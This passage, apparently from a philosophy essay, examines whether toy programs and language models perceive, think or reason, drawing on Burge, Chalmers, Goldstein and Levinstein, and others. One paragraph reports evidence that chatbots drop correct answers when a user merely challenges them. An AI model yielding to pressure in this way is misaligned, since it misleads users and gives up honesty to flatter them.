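w = 2D tan(θ/2).

A box half a metre wide spans about 14.3° at 2 m and 3.6° at 8 m. The angle alone doesn't fix the width, since a box 2 m wide also spans 14.3° when it is 8 m away. But a camera with a laser rangefinder supplies both the angle and the distance, and a few lines of code can do the rest:

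```python
from math import radians, tan

def width(distance, angle):
    return 2 * distance * tan(radians(angle) / 2)

print(round(width(2, 14.25), 2))   # 0.5
print(round(width(8, 3.58), 2))    # 0.5
```

The angle shrinks to a quarter of what it was, but the program still gives the same width for the box. If this is a constancy, and constancies are sufficient for perception, the program perceives the box's width.

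Burge could resist this conclusion by saying that the rangefinder program computes without representing, because the rangefinder supplies the missing number and leaves the program nothing to assume. Ganson and colleagues discuss a similar case in the fruit fly, which turns to follow any movement of the scene. The fly's own turning makes the scene appear to move the other way, and the fly would be paralysed if it responded to that too. Its visual system can correct for this by using the fly's motor signals, with no guesswork. Burge says that cases like this involve computation without representation.

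However, this answer creates a problem for one of his own favourite examples. When both eyes turn inwards to look at a nearby point, the angle between their lines of sight gives the distance to that point, by the same formula in reverse. If the eyes are 6 cm apart and the angle is 1.7°, the point is about 2 m away. Burge counts this as one of the simplest constancies, but Ganson and colleagues point out that the angles and the geometry are enough, so the visual system doesn't have to assume anything. Burge answers that stimulation can be abnormal, and that geometry can't guarantee that the eyes are looking at an object. They reply that this concerns whether something is there, and that the geometry still determines the distance to the point.

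They add that psychologists don't recognise a separate constancy for distance. If any stability through changing stimulation counted as a constancy, then still being able to taste the juniper in a slightly diluted gin would count as one, and taste and smell would be perception after all.

A small change to the program makes it harder to exclude. Suppose the camera has no rangefinder but stands exactly one metre above a level floor. If the box is on the floor and the camera sees its bottom edge at an angle φ below the horizontal, the distance to that edge in metres is D = 1/sin φ. At 2 m, φ is 30°, and the program again gets a width of 0.5 m. If the box is then put on a shelf half a metre high, still 2 m from the camera, the edge is only 14.5° below the horizontal, so the program calculates a distance of 4 m and a width of 1.0 m. It makes this mistake because it assumes that the box is on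 the floor, which is usually true but is false here. The explanation of why mid-grey looks white has the same form.

This version has a real underdetermination problem and overcomes it with an assumption about the world. Burge could still exclude it because, according to Ganson and colleagues, he counts a state as sensory only if it belongs to something capable of behaviour and serves a biological function. Building the program into a wheeled robot would supply the behaviour but not the biological function. That second condition excludes every machine, however good its constancies are, so it needs a separate defence. Anyone who thinks a designed function is as good as an evolved one must either accept that a few lines of code can perceive width or conclude that Burge's standard is too generous.

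### Whether constancies are enough

Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, draw on the philosopher John Haugeland to argue that constancies are not sufficient for perception. They begin with shivering, which has the function of indicating that the body's core is too cold. Shivering can misfire, since a mammal can shiver when its core is warm, but Burge would not call it a representation. A constancy mechanism also has the function of indicating something and can misfire. The main difference seems to be that the constancy mechanism indicates something further away, and they see no reason why distance should matter.

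Burge's reason is that a constancy mechanism separates the world from its effects on the perceiver, which resembles telling reality from appearance. Adams and Maher reply that a retinal image is not an appearance, because it is as real as the box and doesn't present anything as being a certain way. They also doubt that perception depends on variation in the image, because a sphere casts the same round outline from every side, and it would be odd if people perceived cubes but not spheres.

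The sphere is a weak example because a flat disc facing the viewer would cast the same outline, and the visual system still has to determine which is there. Burge can also answer the point about distance. A physiologist can explain why a mammal shivers when it is warm just by finding what triggered the response, whereas an engineer explaining why the program doubled the width of the box has to mention the program's assumption about the floor. The two kinds of error do differ, but this doesn't show that the second kind belongs to a perceiver.

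Adams and Maher also argue that a perceiver has to hold itself to a standard of accuracy, by changing its own behaviour in response to its inaccuracies. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window can't do anything about it. Constancy mechanisms can't correct themselves either. They regularly get the sizes of objects wrong in predictable ways and never adjust. They may still contribute to perception as parts of a larger system that can correct itself. Adams and Maher suggest vervet monkeys as a possible case, since adults may punish infants for false alarm calls, though the evidence is uncertain.

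This requirement may be too strict for animals, and a machine can meet it easily. A frog that judged the size of its prey correctly would not count as perceiving unless it could also correct a wrong judgment. Suppose the rangefinder in the first program always reads 0.2 m too far. The program would calculate a width of 0.55 m when the box is 2 m away and 0.51 m when it is 8 m away. With a few more lines of code, it could compare the two widths, solve for the error, and subtract 0.2 m from every later reading. It would then be correcting its own inaccuracy. Adams and Maher say only that perceiving requires self-correction, so they could still deny that this program perceives, but they would need another reason.

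In *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, Springle (2019) questions whether the visual system aims at accuracy at all, because perceptual constancies are imperfect. In experiments on size and shape, the results depend on what the experimenter asks. People asked how big an object looks often give an answer between its real size and the size of its image. When asked how big they believe it really is, they get it right or overcorrect. In 1902, Franz Hillebrand found that people who tried to make black cords on a table look parallel set them further apart at the far end. The philosopher Gary Hatfield argues in *On Perceptual Constancy* that perception tends towards constancy but usually falls short of it.

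An imperfect constancy can still produce states with accuracy conditions. If a box half a metre wide looks 45 cm wide, the error is 5 cm. The findings count more strongly against Burge's claim that such systems have the function of representing the world accurately. Springle points to computer vision systems that turn a camera to follow a suspect without identifying what they are following. If animal vision mainly guides action in this way, its states might be appropriate or inappropriate to the situation without having to be true of it.

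Burge's border between perception and sensation is also less secure than he needs, because the stimulus may contain more information than he assumes. When the light on a scene changes, the ratio between the retina's responses to two surfaces can stay nearly constant. Foster and Nascimento showed in 1994 that such ratios could, in principle, support constancy for the relations between colours. An eye that responded to them would need no assumption about the lighting, so its constancy would be closer to detecting a complicated feature of the light. Some of the constancies Burge relies on might then turn out to be registration rather than perception.

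Ganson and colleagues make a further objection based on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of behaviour. A rat that finds treats near white walls starts to follow white walls, and stops if the treats stop. Its behaviour depends on what the sight of white indicates. An instinctive response is different, even if a constancy mechanism triggers it. The animal would keep responding in the same way if the triggering state came to indicate something else, so what the state indicates does not help explain the behaviour.

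Burge wants to use accuracy conditions to explain how an animal comes to be in the state, including under an illusion, which is a separate task from explaining what the animal then does. His account can survive the objection if a state counts as a representation whenever accuracy conditions explain how the animal came to be in it. Dretske's test is useful for the self-editing thermostat program, which looks a little like the rat because it changes after a cold day. If someone moved its sensor to an unheated hall, the program would go on using the readings as before, although they would now indicate the hall's temperature. Unlike the rat, which can discover that white walls no longer lead to food, the program can't discover that its sensor has moved.

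### Functions, plants and things outside the body

Some philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. Such theories often count too many things as representing, because simple detectors have functions too. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, tries to solve this problem by combining a function-based account with some of Burge's ideas about constancy. Such an account easily excludes an ordinary wall thermostat, because the metal strip bends with its own temperature and nothing in the device recovers a constant property from varying stimulation.

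Constancy also helps explain what a perception represents. When someone sees a snake, light from it forms a snake-shaped pattern on the retina, which leads to a state in the brain. A function-based theory has to explain why the brain state represents the snake and not the pattern. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, appeals to constancy mechanisms, which produce the same brain state from many different retinal patterns when the distant object is the same.

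Research on frogs gives some support to this idea. Experiments showed that a frog's feeding response varies with the real size of an object, at least some of the time. Frogs usually ignore large, distant objects that cast small spots on the retina, but they do respond to small, nearby objects that cast large spots. Before these experiments, scientists thought the response depended on cells that detect small dark spots on the retina.

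Garson objects in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that a core part of Schulte's solution is only a more restrictive version of Dretske's 1986 proposal. Schulte (2022) defends his account in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* and rejects the Dretskean alternative. Balthazar argues in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that colour is still a problem for Schulte's account because of the way light and surfaces combine to stimulate the eye. Even if the account succeeds, it will exclude the program that assumes a level floor only if functions given by designers don't count.

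Matthen, in *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, distinguishes perceiving from detecting differently. He holds that a subject perceives something when it senses that thing as distinct from itself. Sensing requires only that the organism have receptors that put it into different states in different circumstances, and that those states have the function of triggering suitable responses.

Plants meet this lower standard. If someone lays a potted plant on its side, small bodies inside certain cells sink to the new bottom, the cells send a signal, and the stem gradually bends upwards. The plant responds to gravity, which is outside it, without having to represent gravity as outside. Even a Venus flytrap doesn't need to represent the fly. Matthen describes its trap as a program with three rules. A touch on a trigger hair puts the resting plant on alert, another touch during the alert closes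 the trap, and the alert ends after about 20 seconds.

A root can grow towards moisture by responding to conditions at its surface, and random movement can take it around a stone. But an animal that walks around an obstacle to reach a distant target has to keep track of the target while it can't sense it. In a 1946 experiment, rats learned an indirect route to food. The researchers then replaced the maze with paths radiating from the starting point, and the rats ran straight to the food or close to it. Matthen takes such shortcuts as evidence of an inner map that includes both the animal and the things around it.

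Matthen's standard excludes the self-editing thermostat program because the program stores a temperature but no location, and cannot mark the room as something apart from itself. The rangefinder program comes slightly closer to meeting the standard, since it stores a distance from its own camera, but it never uses the distance to move around or reach the box. A warehouse robot that marks its own position and the positions of shelves on a map, and finds a new route when a pallet blocks the aisle, would behave as Matthen's evidence for perception describes. He restricts perception to animals in contrast with plants, bacteria and other living things. His reasons don't obviously rule out such a robot, except that his definition of sensing also mentions biological functions.

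### Constancy in vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that can take both images and text as input. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 of them on the constancy of colour, size and shape. The paper gives the number of experiments as 236 in some places and 253 in another. The materials it lists add up to 253, with 223 photographs and videos, 25 items from classic psychology experiments and five AI-generated images.

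Average accuracy was 0.72 for shape, 0.59 for colour and 0.58 for size. Individual models ranged from below 0.20 to above 0.90, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the best. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points overall and 13 points for size constancy, where the gain was greatest. The leading models in the study date from 2024, so its averages probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

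Newer tests cover other parts of vision. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) found large gaps between people and models on puzzles made from simple shapes, and the models did worse as the puzzles became more complex. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) examines how models perceive and misperceive the appearance of materials. Neither test shows whether a model that answers correctly has a constancy in Burge's sense.

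Sun and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results. A model might have functional constancy, meaning that its states really stay the same when lighting, distance or angle changes. It might instead have only correlational constancy, because its training data included enough similar pictures. For example, a model may give the same size for a distant car and a near one just because it has learned that cars are about the same size.

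The human experiments that Springle reviews strengthen this worry. People answer differently when asked how big something looks and how big they believe it is, and the second question lets them use general knowledge. A model's written answer may mix the two in the same way. A better test would use unfamiliar objects at many distances and check whether the model's estimate of size stays constant. It would also include scenes where a normally reliable cue misleads, such as a box on a hidden shelf. If the model's errors followed the false cue, they would be good evidence of how it estimates size.

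*Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models on images of the same kind of object in different colours, sizes and textures, including unusual ones, so that familiar combinations help them less. Models trained on the limited data available to an infant encoded size better than web-trained models but failed to distinguish colours. The web-trained models linked colours to words well but had little advantage on size. The attributes a model can track therefore depend heavily on its training data.

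This dependence doesn't show that a model's constancy is fake, because animal vision also relies on regularities in past environments, such as the fact that objects rarely change shape as someone walks around them. The important question is whether the model's constancy extends to new objects and conditions. The best models may well meet Burge's standard for some properties, if designed functions count, but high scores on verbal questions don't show that they do.

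### Reading files, logs and source code

By Burge's standard, reading text from a file is registration at most, though people often say that a program "sees" what is in the file. When the self-editing thermostat program opens its source file and finds `THRESHOLD = 19.0`, it copies the characters from the disk into memory. The same text normally arrives as the same bytes, so the program doesn't have to work out a hidden cause from ambiguous evidence. It makes no difference that the file contains the program's own code.

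Reading a log is even less like perceiving. Burge requires present stimulation to control a sensory state, whereas a log contains yesterday's temperatures. If anything in the system perceived the room, it did so when the sensor took the readings. A program that opens the log later is reading a record, like a person looking up last week's weather.

Computers can store the letter é as one byte or as two, depending on the encoding. Some programs guess the encoding by assuming that the text contains the letters that usually occur, which lets them recover the same letter from different bytes. When that assumption fails, they can read the two-byte form as two one-byte characters and turn "café" into "cafÃ©". This has the same pattern as a constancy and its illusions, but it would be strange to say that the program perceives the é, which is another reason to doubt that the pattern alone is sufficient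 for perception.

Reading may still count as sensing under a looser definition. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) separates three ideas that people associate with the senses: input from outside, sensory experience, and picture-like or analogue representation. His working definition requires only one of them, so text input would count as a sense for a language model, and presumably for the thermostat program too.

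### Whether thinking requires perceiving

Many critics of language models argue that a system can't really think if its only access to the world is through text. Chalmers breaks this argument into two premises and a conclusion.

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Nothing can really think without senses.
3. So language models don't really think.

The argument has a long history. David Hume held that all our simple ideas come from impressions. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem by asking how the symbols in a computer could mean anything without a sensory connection to what they stand for.

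Chalmers accepts that premise 1 is true on some definitions of a sense, and mainly attacks premise 2. He asks us to imagine a pure thinker, which has never had any senses or mental imagery. It might judge that one plus one is two, then prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a thinker seems conceivable, and he argues that what seems conceivable is possible unless we find a specific reason why it isn't. If a pure thinker is possible, thought does not require senses.

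He then looks for such a reason in several theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or the environment. Each is plausible for some concepts but much less so for all of them. The concept of red may depend partly on experience, and the concept of water may require some connection to water, but it doesn't follow that the concept of two needs anything similar.

The weakest step in the argument is from what we can conceive to what is possible. Science might discover that all human thinking depends on some underlying process that requires senses, and the imagined being might lack that process. Chalmers admits that his case is not conclusive, but replies that a being which met all our ordinary conditions for thinking would be thinking, or doing something just as important. He also accepts that a human born without senses would very likely never learn to think. That would mean humans need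 senses to develop thought, not that senses are part of what thinking is.

A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes and its own existence, but it could not fully grasp the concepts "red" or "loud", or pick out a particular object as "that one". Language would remove some of these limits. A chain of earlier uses connects the name "Obama" to the man, and someone who learns the name from text can think about him through that chain. But a text-only thinker would still only partly understand "red", like a colour scientist who had spent her whole life in a black-and-white room.

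Goldstein and Levinstein give a similar reply to the grounding objection in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a language model's states, so cats are causally connected to the model. A thing doesn't even have to cause its representation directly. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A capable model might also form hypotheses about what produces the text it receives, as scientists do about things too small to see, though Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for this.

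Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss a thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An extremely intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them without ever seeing the islands. Then a message describes a new catapult. Bender and Koller think the octopus won't know what the message is about. Goldstein and Levinstein say this is unclear because it depends on what is inside the octopus. If the octopus has a detailed inner model of the catapult and uses it to predict how the catapult will behave, the fact that it hasn't seen the catapult is a much weaker reason to deny that it represents one.

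Experiments on colour show how much structure a system can learn from text alone. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Patel and Pavlick gave the text-only model GPT-3 examples that matched the names of reddish colours to numerical colour codes. The model could then match names to codes for blues, which suggests that it had learned how the colours relate to one another. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the inner states of language models' middle layers correspond to a standard map of human colour perception. The correspondence disappears in later layers, which specialise in predicting words, and is stronger when the text includes a basic colour term.

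Structure alone can't determine what a state represents, because several sets of properties can be related in the same way. The causal history of the words could help settle which set the model's states are about, but it would not give the model the experience of seeing red. If premise 2 requires that experience for thoughts about colour, it may be right about those thoughts, but the requirement would not extend to thoughts about arithmetic.

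The grounding objection also applies to fewer systems than it once did. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that vision-language models use the same basic architecture as text-only models and process images and words in a shared space. If those models perceive, the objection no longer applies to them. Even if they don't, Chalmers's argument leaves open whether they think. He doesn't claim that any current language model thinks. He takes thinking to require concepts, which a system could lack even if it could see very well.

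## Thinking as reasoning with concepts

A concept is a part of a thought that can recur in other thoughts. Someone who thinks that the kettle is hot can use the same concept of heat to think that the bath is hot. Many philosophers hold that a system thinks only if its thoughts contain concepts and it can reason from one thought to another. This standard is stricter than McCarthy's or Dennett's. The main difficulty is to define reasoning broadly enough to include infants and animals without also including a few lines of code.

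### Language, recombination and absent things

Davidson set the most demanding condition, holding that a creature can have thoughts only if it can express them in a language and interpret other speakers. He argued that to believe something, a creature has to understand that the belief could be false, and that it can learn this only by comparing its view of the world with other people's. Interpreters also have to apply a principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is mostly rational and right.

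Carruthers rejects this condition. He points out that most people find nothing odd in the idea of thought without language, and that cognitive scientists routinely explain the behaviour of creatures without language by attributing thoughts to them. Besides infants, Davidson's condition excludes people who have lost their language to aphasia. It also has the strange result that a honeybee fails but a language model might pass, depending on whether its sentences mean anything.

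The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition that doesn't mention language. Under his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that b is F and that a is G. For example, anyone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is empty can also think that the bath is hot and that the kettle is empty. A thinker with concepts of ten things and ten properties could therefore think at least 100 simple thoughts.

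Carruthers agrees that human thought meets this constraint, but attributes this to our ability to suppose things, as a child does when pretending that a banana is a telephone. He argues that supposing is useful only to a creature that already forms beliefs, draws conclusions and makes plans, so the ability evolved late and can't be what gave the first thinkers their minds.

He keeps a weaker version of the constraint. A creature that can think that a is F must be able to think that some other thing is F, and that a has some other property. An animal might be able to think that there is water by the rock, water by the tree and a snake by the rock, without being able to combine all its concepts freely. Some recombination is enough to show that the thoughts have parts. The parts must also affect what the creature does. For example, you leave your new plants unwatered if you believe it will rain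 here today, but you water them if you believe it will rain here next week.

The self-editing thermostat program fails even the weaker version. It compares the latest reading with the threshold but never with the goal. A programmer could add `t < GOAL` in seconds by recombining parts of the source code, but the program can't because it only changes one number.

Language models easily write new combinations of words, but so does a program that fills in "the ___ is ___" at random from two lists. A good test therefore has to check whether the system can use the combinations. If you tell a current model that the bath is hot and the kettle is empty, it can advise you to wait before getting in and to fill the kettle before switching it on.

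The processing behind such advice may still differ from ours. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) cites research suggesting that transformers, the type of network behind language models, don't use variable binding, the ability to hold a pattern such as "x is hot" and substitute different things for x. It also cites evidence that transformers recombine ideas only to a limited extent. The research dates from 2024 or earlier, so it may not hold for 2026 models.

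The philosopher Elisabeth Camp adds that a thinker must be able to think about things that nothing in its surroundings brings to mind. A person can worry about the heating bill in July. The thermostat program uses yesterday's readings, but only when its log triggers it by reaching 1,440 entries. A language model starts from a prompt, which looks like a stimulus, but a short prompt about Napoleon contains very little of what the reply covers. In a scaffold, a model can also work for hours mainly on text it wrote itself. By then the original prompt explains little of what the model is doing, so it arguably meets Camp's condition.

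### Three accounts of inference

Having thoughts with parts is different from reasoning with them. Someone who goes from "it rained last night" to "the ground is wet" because the first thought supports the second is making an inference. Going from "Paris" to "France" just because the two often occur together is an associative transition. Gottlieb and colleagues compare three accounts of what makes a step an inference.

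Paul Boghossian holds that to infer a conclusion, thinkers must take their premises to support it. If you see that the streets are wet and conclude that it rained, you treat the wet streets as a good reason to believe it rained. He denies that this requires thoughts about your own thoughts, but he regards inferring as something people do and can do badly, so others can hold them responsible for it. The thermostat program does not treat a temperature reading as a reason for anything.

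Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that this describes only the more sophisticated inferences. For them, the thoughts in a basic inference must have parts arranged like the parts of a sentence, the mind's architecture must contain a rule that applies to them because of that arrangement, and nothing else may intervene. One such rule is to conclude G(X) from F(X) and "if F(X) then G(X)". It applies equally to "the chair is black" and "the couch is brown", since both have the form F(X). A mind can contain the rule and still often fail to follow it, for instance when distracted.

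It is very easy to write a program that follows such a rule:

```python
facts = {("wet", "path"), ("wet", "grass")}
rules = [("wet", "slippery")]
for f, g in rules:
    facts |= {(g, x) for p, x in facts if p == f}
```

The program derives that the path and the grass are slippery, and it would process any other words the same way. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can deny that it reasons, because their account covers only steps between mental states and nothing in this example makes the string "path" a thought about a path. Their rule distinguishes reasoning from other kinds of thinking, but we can't use it to determine whether a system has thoughts.

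Cameron Buckner wanted an account of reasoning that would cover animals and infants. In his example, a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack, though lions rarely hunt giraffes because they kick. When a lioness sees a giraffe in the sand, she judges that the situation is like the earlier ones and attacks. Buckner holds that such judgements of similarity are the simplest inferences, and that inference is a refined form of association. If he is right, language models could reason even if they work by association.

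### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue as follows.

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows because nothing can be both rational and not rational. They define a rational thinker as one that makes correct inferences in most cases. An inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion.

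According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the case for premise 2 is that all of ChatGPT's evidence would be about words. If it believed that "Paris" usually comes after "the capital of France is" and concluded that Paris is the capital of France, it would be confusing a name with a city. Stoljar and Zhang allow that its conclusions might also be about words. Its inferences could then be correct, but it would be reasoning only about text.

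Premise 2 therefore depends on what a model's inner states are about, which researchers have begun to investigate. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a board. Researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict from the model's inner states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also played equally well in games that began with a first move left out of its training data.

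A probe can find information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that researchers can test for this by editing the part of the inner state that marks a square as black so that it marks the square as white, then checking whether the model's next move suits the altered board. They report that models' outputs do depend on inner states in this way. It is more natural to describe such a state as being about the square than about the text "D4". A critic can reply that for this model the board is only a pattern in the lists of moves, but premise 2 now depends on that reply being right, both for this model and for ordinary language models.

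Stoljar and Zhang intend premise 1 as a rule with exceptions, so the well-known biases in human reasoning don't refute it. In a passage that Gottlieb and colleagues quote, they argue that if a supposed thinker "in no case at all responds correctly to its evidence", it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an irrational system still thinks, because being irrational in the relevant sense means making incorrect inferences, and making inferences is a way of thinking. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. All three accounts allow for incorrect inferences. People can take a bad reason to be a good one. An architecture could contain a bad rule, such as concluding F(X) from G(X) and "if F(X) then G(X)". A lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked in the head has still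 made an inference.

This is clearly right about a single mistake, but Stoljar and Zhang were describing someone who gets everything wrong. A teacher can recognise a faulty step because the steps around it make sense, and Davidson's principle of charity has a similar basis. If a pupil answered every sum with an unrelated number, the teacher would have no reason to think that the pupil had attempted the sums. But if the pupil always added one too many, the teacher could soon work out what the pupil was doing. Premise 1 is therefore too strong as it stands, because to recognise an inference we need some pattern that connects premises and conclusions, but it doesn't have to be a correct one.

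A higher standard of rationality would make it even less plausible. Carruthers points out that people can't follow even a rule as simple as checking a new belief for consistency with all their old ones. Doing this by brute force for 100 independent beliefs would mean going through 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of true and false, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion combinations a second. But a modest standard need not exclude animals. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, argue that other animals also form beliefs rationally.

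### A test for association

Premise 1 also leaves out systems that think without being either rational or irrational. When the smell of a dish makes someone feel sick by association, they haven't drawn a conclusion, so they haven't reasoned well or badly. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think, they probably think only by association. They ask what kind of steps models would make between mental states, without trying to prove that models have such states.

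They test whether a step is associative by asking whether reasons can change it. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. Afterwards its smell makes them feel sick, even once they learn that the fish had been poisoned. Two methods other than giving reasons can change an association. In extinction, one of the paired things keeps appearing without the other. A dog that salivates at the sound of a bell, for example, stops after hearing it repeatedly without getting food. In counterconditioning, the thing acquires an opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog to stay in the yard. If only these two methods can directly change a step, the step is probably associative.

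They apply the test to four ways of changing what a language model does.

1. Developers can continue its training on text. A toy model that has only ever read "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". After it has trained on the whole of Wikipedia, it may follow "sleep" with "peacefully". This is extinction.
2. Developers can train the model on people's ratings of its replies. If raters give "that's a stupid question" low scores, the model stops writing it. This is counterconditioning.
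3. Users can change a setting such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word. This doesn't act on any particular step, so it reveals no more about the model's thinking than wiring electrodes into a brain would reveal about a person's.
4. Users can talk to the model, which is the difficult case.

The first two classifications are less secure than they look, because training can produce something other than associations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study by Nanda and colleagues of a network that learned clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). At first, the network memorised the practice sums and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it had learned a general procedure that worked on new sums, and further training removed the memorised answers.

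The training method stayed the same throughout, but by the end it had produced something much more like Levesque's Book B, the short manual for adding, than a list of pairs. More training could also damage the procedure, since training can change any part of a network, but that would not make the procedure an association. A child may learn long multiplication by having answers marked right or wrong, and we still count the child as following a method.

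### Changing a model's answer by talking to it

Suppose a model writes that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, then withdraws the answer when a user replies that Baltimore isn't in Texas. This looks like a change of mind for a good reason, unlike the lutefisk case, where information made no difference. Gottlieb and colleagues give a harder example, in which a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and the model has to say what goes with 4. The model answers 9, apparently having worked out that y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like real learning and not much like association.

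They still deny that the model has responded to a reason. A fact can be your reason for changing your mind only if you believe it. A language model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its parameters, which don't change during a conversation. So the model can't come to believe what the user tells it, and the user's remark can't become its reason. They also consider whether the remark might work by directing the model's attention. But on the account they use, attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, and they started by asking whether the model makes inferences.

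The claim about parameters is the weakest part of this argument. It treats all beliefs as lasting, although Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgements as thoughts. A person with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes, but during it they can still follow an argument and change their mind. Goldstein and Levinstein look for a model's representations in its activations, the temporary patterns of activity that arise as it processes a text, and these change with every new sentence.

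A good reason also doesn't have to change how someone reasons in general. You normally infer from last night's rain that the ground is wet. If somebody tells you that a tarpaulin covered the lawn, you stop inferring this about the lawn but still infer it elsewhere. Likewise, we should expect a model's parameters to stay the same when a user gives it a new premise.

A changed answer isn't enough to show reasoning, though, because the model may have changed it for a bad reason. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) reviews evidence that chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. A model that gives way to "are you sure?" is responding to pressure. An experiment could distinguish this from reasoning by giving the same model a sound objection, an unsound objection in similar words, and bare insistence. If the model reasons, the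 sound objection should sway it much more than the other two.

Muhammad tried something similar on a very small scale. He asked a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then gave it evidence against one of its premises. He judged that it made only local changes to its answer. This is the right kind of test, but a single answer from one model can't support a general conclusion.

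Mathematics provides a better one. By late 2026, language models had proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they could not have found the proofs in their training data. They had written some of these proofs in formal languages that let a computer check every step. How a model reaches a proof matters even more here than the proof itself. Suppose that, while working on a problem, it guesses that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The model then drops the guess, keeps the parts of its argument that don't depend on it, and looks for another way to do the rest.

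Extinction weakens an association gradually, through repetition. Here, forty cases in a row linked the formula with primes, and a single exception outweighed them all because it was a counterexample. Nobody rewarded the model or changed its parameters. By the standard of the lutefisk example, the model has responded to a reason. The steps of a formal proof also depend on the structure of its sentences, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, but that doesn't show that the model has a built-in rule for making such steps.

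Gottlieb and colleagues can answer that a system can do something that requires inference without itself making the inference. Seeing how large an object is requires inference, for example, but the person who sees it doesn't do that reasoning. Another possibility is that the model produces thousands of steps by association and a separate proof checker rejects the invalid ones, in which case the checker does most of the reasoning.

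Researchers could test both ideas. They could remove the checker and see whether the model still finds its own mistakes. They could also replace "1,681 = 41 × 41" in its notes with a true but irrelevant calculation. If the model then kept its guess, the counterexample must have been what made it drop the guess before. Unless the models that prove new theorems do poorly on such tests, it is hard to believe that they only associate.

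### Whether language models have beliefs

To assess whether a system has beliefs, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from existing theories of representation. The system's inner states must carry information about the world, affect what it does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that matches what they represent, and result from some process of selection, such as evolution or training. They find good evidence that language models meet all five.

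Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, since these also require stable dispositions to act. A model that recommends saving in one conversation and spending in the next, with nothing to explain the difference, has no obvious goal. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can pursue complicated plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

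In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from ordinary observations rather than theories, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when asked for the capital of France. They argue from its ability to answer questions and make suggestions that it has a full mind, including beliefs and desires.

They also identify two common fallacies on the other side. One is to say that a model is "just" autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but that doesn't mean he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is valuable although it is made of linen and cotton. The other fallacy is to treat strange mistakes as proof that there is no mind. Nobody doubts that small children have minds, though they make things up and walk away in the middle of conversations.

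Both points are correct, but they only remove objections and don't show that "ChatGPT understands the question" is an accurate observation. Someone who talked to Block's lookup machine would say the same of it and be wrong. Block found this out by looking at how the machine produces its replies. That method is less useful to Cappelen and Dever, because they argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, can't reveal a model's mental states.

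Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the two most common ways of arguing that models have no minds. The first is to point to their failures, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". But a model receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so this mistake may be more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

Other mistakes resemble human ones. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle says the mother died. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, but we don't conclude from this that people can't reason.

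The second way is to explain a model's behaviour by its origin or mechanism: it only predicts the next word, or only multiplies matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation undermines the mental one only if the two are incompatible and the mechanical one is better. Often they are compatible. To predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model may have to learn some logic. The mechanical explanation also isn't obviously better, since "it multiplies matrices" fits every possible output and so can't be used to predict a particular one. They accept that this type of argument is more plausible against a model's reports of conscious experience, because its training data contains so many human reports to copy.

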